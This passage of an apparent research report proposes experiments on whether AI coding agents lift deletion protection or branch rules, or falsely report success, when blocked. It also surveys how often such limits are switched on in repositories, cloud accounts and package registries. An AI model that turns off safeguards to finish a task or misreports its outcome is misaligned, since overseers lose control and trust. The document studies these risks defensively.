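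The comparison should include every session, even those without a refusal, because an agent that lists the databases can see that deletion protection is on. It may then become more careful or turn the protection off before trying to delete anything, and a count of refusals would miss both.

Three runs per condition would be far too few. If an agent lifts the limit after 5% of refusals, researchers need 59 refusals for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. If only 30% of sessions lead to a refusal, getting 59 takes about 200 sessions per model. Model fees need not be a serious obstacle, since Wang and colleagues spent between $0.54 and $47 per model on all their replications. Creating and restoring hundreds of real databases would add to the cost and take much longer.

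A similar experiment could cover branch rules. The agent would have an administrator's GitHub token and a pull request that fails a required test for reasons unrelated to the change. The rule requiring the test to pass could be absent, set in the repository where the token can edit it, or set for the whole organization by an owner whose credential the agent doesn't have. Researchers could use the log to tell whether an agent switched off the rule to merge or falsely reported success.

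The agents might also recognize that they are being tested, since a new account with one invented database could look suspicious. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests. Researchers could reduce the problem by giving the project a realistic history and starting some sessions after several hours of ordinary work, which would also make the test more like the reported deletions.

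## How many organizations have these limits switched on

However reliable a limit is, it only works where someone has turned it on. "Switched on", the second factor of the product, is the share of covered harm that occurs where a limit is active. To measure it, researchers would have to find where agents do harm and check the settings there, which no study found so far has done. The available figures give the share of repositories, companies or packages that have a limit, usually in samples that outsiders or a vendor could easily observe.

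### Branch protection on public repositories

The largest measurement uses Scorecard, a free tool from OpenSSF that grades a repository's security practices from 0 to 10. Its branch protection check awards points in steps, and a branch gets nothing for a later step until it meets every condition of the earlier ones. A 2024 version of the scoring works as follows:

| Score | Conditions anyone can check | Further conditions, if the tool has administrator access |
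|---|---|---|
| 3 | No force pushes and no deletion | None |
| 6 | One required approval | Pull requests required, branch up to date before merging, latest push approved |
| 8 | One required status check | None |
| 9 | Two required approvals, and review by code owners | None |
| 10 | None | New commits cancel old approvals, and the rules apply to administrators |

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected scores for 146,951 GitHub repositories, each containing one npm package that at least one other package depends on. On branch protection, 85.9% of the repositories scored 0 and 14% scored between 1 and 10.

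A repository can score above 0 just by banning force pushes and branch deletion. An agent could still push a bad commit straight to main. So by this measure, at most 14% of repositories require an approval, and probably far fewer.

Some teams review code without a rule that requires it. Scorecard has a separate check for code review, which covers about the last 30 commits. 24% of the repositories scored above 0 on it, so at least 10% showed some review but no branch protection that the tool could detect. An agent with write access could skip the review in those repositories.

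For maintenance, 86.7% of the repositories also scored 0, which usually means that the project had almost no activity in the previous 90 days. Agents have little to do in a dormant project, so the relevant figure is the share of the other 13.3% that is protected. The totals don't determine that share, because the protected 14% could include every active repository or none of them.

The sample leaves out repositories that contain several packages, such as the one for typescript-eslint, a code-checking tool. Many of these repositories belong to larger teams, and in Zahan and Williams' data, repositories with more contributors were considerably more likely to review code. The 14% may therefore understate protection in the projects that most people rely on.

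### What an outsider can see

A developer can check a repository's branch rules in a minute, but only with the right access. OpenSSF advises teams to give Scorecard a token that can read the repository's administration settings if they want it to detect their classic branch rules. Researchers can't get such tokens for thousands of other people's repositories.

A scan without the token may miss classic rules, which makes protection look rarer than it is. It can also overstate protection, because Scorecard treats the conditions in the table's last column as met when it lacks administrator access. A repository that should score 9 can therefore score 10, even if its administrators are exempt from every rule.

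Rulesets are easier to measure because Scorecard can read the same settings without administrator access. But it marks administrators as exempt whenever a ruleset has any bypass actor, so a team that exempts only one release bot gets the same mark as a team that exempts all its administrators.

Exempting administrators from a rule can lower the estimate a lot. Suppose agents run in 100 repositories, 40 of which require review. Administrators are exempt in 30 of those 40, and in half of those 30 the agent has an administrator's token. The rule then restricts the agent in only 25 repositories (10 + 15), although a survey would count 40. An exemption should count only once when the rates are multiplied, and the simplest method is to treat the rule as off for an exempt agent. No figure was found for how many branch rules bind administrators, so Kaschimer's belief that many teams leave administrators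 exempt remains untested.

Public scans don't cover private repositories, where companies usually keep the code that runs their business. GitHub could count the rules in those repositories without naming anyone. OpenSSF says that its Scorecard isn't meant to be a definitive report and that the choice of checks and weights is opinionated.

### Code-owner files

CODEOWNERS files are easier to count because anyone can see whether a public repository has one. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) found them in 675 of the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories (6.75%), using data up to October 9, 2024. Of those files, 645 were valid.

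Because the file enforces nothing without a branch rule, the share of these repositories that require a code owner's approval is at most 6.75%.

Of the 645 valid files, 410 had a pattern that matches every file in the repository, including CODEOWNERS, which GitHub advises protecting. Only 16 had a separate line for the CODEOWNERS file in its usual folder.

The most-starred repositories aren't typical, and those with a CODEOWNERS file are larger still, with a median of 204 contributors against 135 in a comparison group without one. *An Empirical Study on Workflows and Security Policies in Popular GitHub Repositories* (Ayala and Garcia, 2023) found that 19% of the 4,894 most-starred repositories it examined had a security policy in December 2022, compared with 7% of its whole sample of about 173,000. A security policy is a file that explains how to report a vulnerability. If CODEOWNERS files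 follow the same pattern, far fewer than 6.75% of ordinary repositories have one.

### Cloud settings

Outsiders can't read a company's cloud settings, so the figures come from vendors that monitor their customers' accounts. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) uses September 2026 data from thousands of its customers. Companies that pay for monitoring are probably larger and more careful than the small firms in the case reports.

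Of these customers, 96% use AWS Organizations, which a company needs before it can use service control policies (SCPs). But 14%, up from 9% in 2025, run servers in the management account, where SCPs have no effect.

Datadog also measured data perimeters, which are rules that accept a request only from a trusted account or network. The percentages are shares of the companies that had at least one S3 bucket, private network endpoint, SCP or resource control policy:

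| How the company sets the perimeter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | 40% | 55% |
| S3 bucket policy | 33% | 47% |
| Policy on a private network endpoint | 13% | 19% |
| Service control policy | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policy | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The share of companies whose SCPs block deletions could be higher or lower than 2.3%, because Datadog counted only policies that test certain attributes of a request, such as its network address or the organization it came from. The online shop's policy described earlier blocks the deletion of databases, but Datadog would not have counted it because it tests only the caller's role. The perimeter policies that Datadog did count may not restrict deletion.

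The 55% is also a poor guide to how many companies are safe from their own agents. A data perimeter mainly stops people from using stolen credentials outside the company's network. An agent on a developer's laptop normally uses the company's credentials from inside that network, so the perimeter would usually allow its requests.

The report has no figures on deletion protection, versioning or locked backups. Another vendor may have some, since any company that scans its customers' accounts could read these settings. Without such figures, it is unclear whether Grigorev's unprotected database at DataTalks.Club was typical.

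### Package registries

Registries' limits are easier to study because registries publish much more about each release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected release histories from five registries up to September 2026. In two npm groups of just over 110 packages each, 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly drawn ones had provenance on at least one release.

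These samples include only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years. In one of them, half of the popular candidates met that condition, compared with 13.7% of the random ones. If none of the excluded packages had provenance, the share with provenance would be roughly 26% of all popular candidates and 4% of all random ones.

Provenance isn't a publish rule, and a package can have it without using trusted publishing. Nx had provenance while its workflow still used a stored token, which attackers stole. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published a stable release with provenance, 19 later published one without it.

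Figures for trusted publishing itself are less complete. PyPI (2025) reported in its annual review that more than 50,000 projects use it and that it accounted for over 20% of files uploaded that year. In Santos-Grueiro's samples, 37% of PyPI packages had a release with a recorded build workflow. His figure can be higher because he counts packages instead of files and leaves out packages that rarely publish. On crates.io, 13% of his sampled packages had used trusted publishing. No comparable share for npm has turned up.

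Trusted publishing limits an agent much more if the package also refuses ordinary tokens. Of the crates.io packages Santos-Grueiro sampled, 26 had a trusted publisher, and 18 of those had switched on that refusal, which is about 9% of all the sampled crates. He also reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI packages, with 41 malicious releases. Refusing tokens would have blocked the 20 releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the 21 that they published from a maintainer's account. An agent that finds a token on a laptop is like the attackers who had only a token, while one that can use a signed-in session is closer to those who used a maintainer's account.

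One of his figures is close to the kind of number needed for the product, because it describes packages where harm occurred. Of 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised, 289 (17.5%) already had provenance or a trusted publisher. A few large campaigns dominate the total, so the 95% interval is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%. The census also goes back to April 2023, more than two years before npm offered trusted publishing. It covers attackers rather than agents, but it shows how much the rate among compromised packages can differ from the 51.4% among popular ones.

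PyPI has required 2FA since January 1, 2024, making it the only one of these controls with complete coverage at a major registry. More than 52% of PyPI's active users have a type that resists phishing, such as a security key. But no type of 2FA stops an agent that has an upload token. On npm, the share of maintainers who keep a token that bypasses 2FA matters more, but no figure for it was found.

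### Defaults, prices and effort

Many of these rates reflect a service's default settings. Datadog's 2024 *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of Azure storage containers that anyone could read fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year. By then, 42% of containers were in accounts that blocked public access. Datadog thinks this is probably because Microsoft began blocking public access by default on accounts created after November 2023.

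Organizations also leave bad defaults in place. Azure automatically creates long-lived keys for Foundry, its service for running AI models, and 97% of the Azure customers in Datadog's 2026 sample have kept that default. Only 17% of companies that use Amazon's counterpart, Bedrock, have such keys for it, but nearly half of those that use Google's Gemini do, so the default can't explain all of the difference.

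PyPI projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow automatically produce attestations, the registry's form of provenance. Sigstore, the open-source project whose technology signs them, credits this default for their rapid adoption. Soon after attestations launched, just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects were publishing them. In 2025, 17% of all uploads to PyPI had one.

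Defaults should therefore also strongly affect how many databases have deletion protection, but the effect will depend on how people create them. Databases created from the command line usually start without protection, so if agents create a growing share of databases that way, the protected proportion could fall even if nobody changes a policy.

GitHub's free plan doesn't offer branch rules for private repositories, so no private repository on that plan has them switched on. A survey that mixes free and paid accounts would therefore partly measure which teams pay for GitHub, as well as which ones choose to use branch rules.

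SCPs are probably so rarely used for perimeters because of the work involved, not the price, since AWS Organizations is free and nearly all of Datadog's customers already have it. Somebody has to write the policy, test it and deal with the deployments it breaks, whereas a bucket policy affects only one bucket. AWS's new default SCP spares new organizations that work, but it doesn't protect databases.

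### Teams that use coding agents

None of the figures above separates teams that run agents from teams that don't, and no study found so far compares the two groups' settings. Teams that run agents could have these limits switched on more often or less often than other teams. Active teams with many contributors may be more likely both to use agents and to protect their branches. But a solo developer whose agents write most of the code may see little reason to require a second person's approval.

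The closest data show only how common coding agents are. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) checked 452 of the most-starred public GitHub repositories and found a file of instructions for coding agents in 48.67% of them. He promotes his own tool for governing agents, but anyone can repeat the count. Such a file doesn't show how often developers use an agent in the repository, whose credential the agent has, or what the branch rules are.

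A researcher could start by comparing rulesets in the roughly 220 of these 452 repositories that have an instruction file with rulesets in the other 232. The margin of error on the difference would be about 9 percentage points, small enough to detect a large gap. The researcher would also have to compare projects of similar size, and the result still wouldn't cover private code or classic rules that outsiders can't see.

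Duma and colleagues found that, in shared repositories, people review agents' pull requests about as often as other people's. This measures what reviewers did, so it doesn't establish how many organizations have these limits switched on. A team can review every change without having a rule that would stop an agent from pushing directly to main.

### The second factor, limit by limit

The table gives the best available figure for each limit. Of the harm by agents that a limit covers, some share occurs where the limit is switched on, and none of these figures measures that share.

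| Limit | Share with it on | Sample and date |
|---|---|---|
| Any branch protection | 14% | 146,951 public repositories with npm packages, published 2025 (Zahan and Williams) |
| Required approval | No figure found, but at most 14% by the same measure | Same sample |
| Branch rules that bind administrators | No figure found | None |
| Branch rules on private repositories | No figure found | None |
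| Required code-owner approval | No figure found, but at most 6.75% | 10,000 most-starred public repositories, October 2024 (Lulla and colleagues) |
| Deletion protection on databases | No figure found | None |
| Versioning or delayed deletion | No figure found | None |
| Locked backups | No figure found | None |
| SCP that denies deletion | No figure found | None; the 2.3% from Datadog counts data perimeters |
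| Trusted publishing on PyPI | Over 20% of uploaded files | All uploads in 2025 (PyPI) |
| Trusted publishing on crates.io | 13% | Regularly updated packages, to September 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) |
| Trusted publishing on npm | No figure found | None |
| Refusal of tokens on crates.io | 18 of 26 packages | Sampled packages with a trusted publisher, October 2026 (Santos-Grueiro) |
| Refusal of tokens or staged-only publishing on npm | No figure found | None |
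| 2FA on PyPI accounts | Required for all | Since January 2024 (PyPI) |
| Any of these limits, in teams that run coding agents | No figure found | None |
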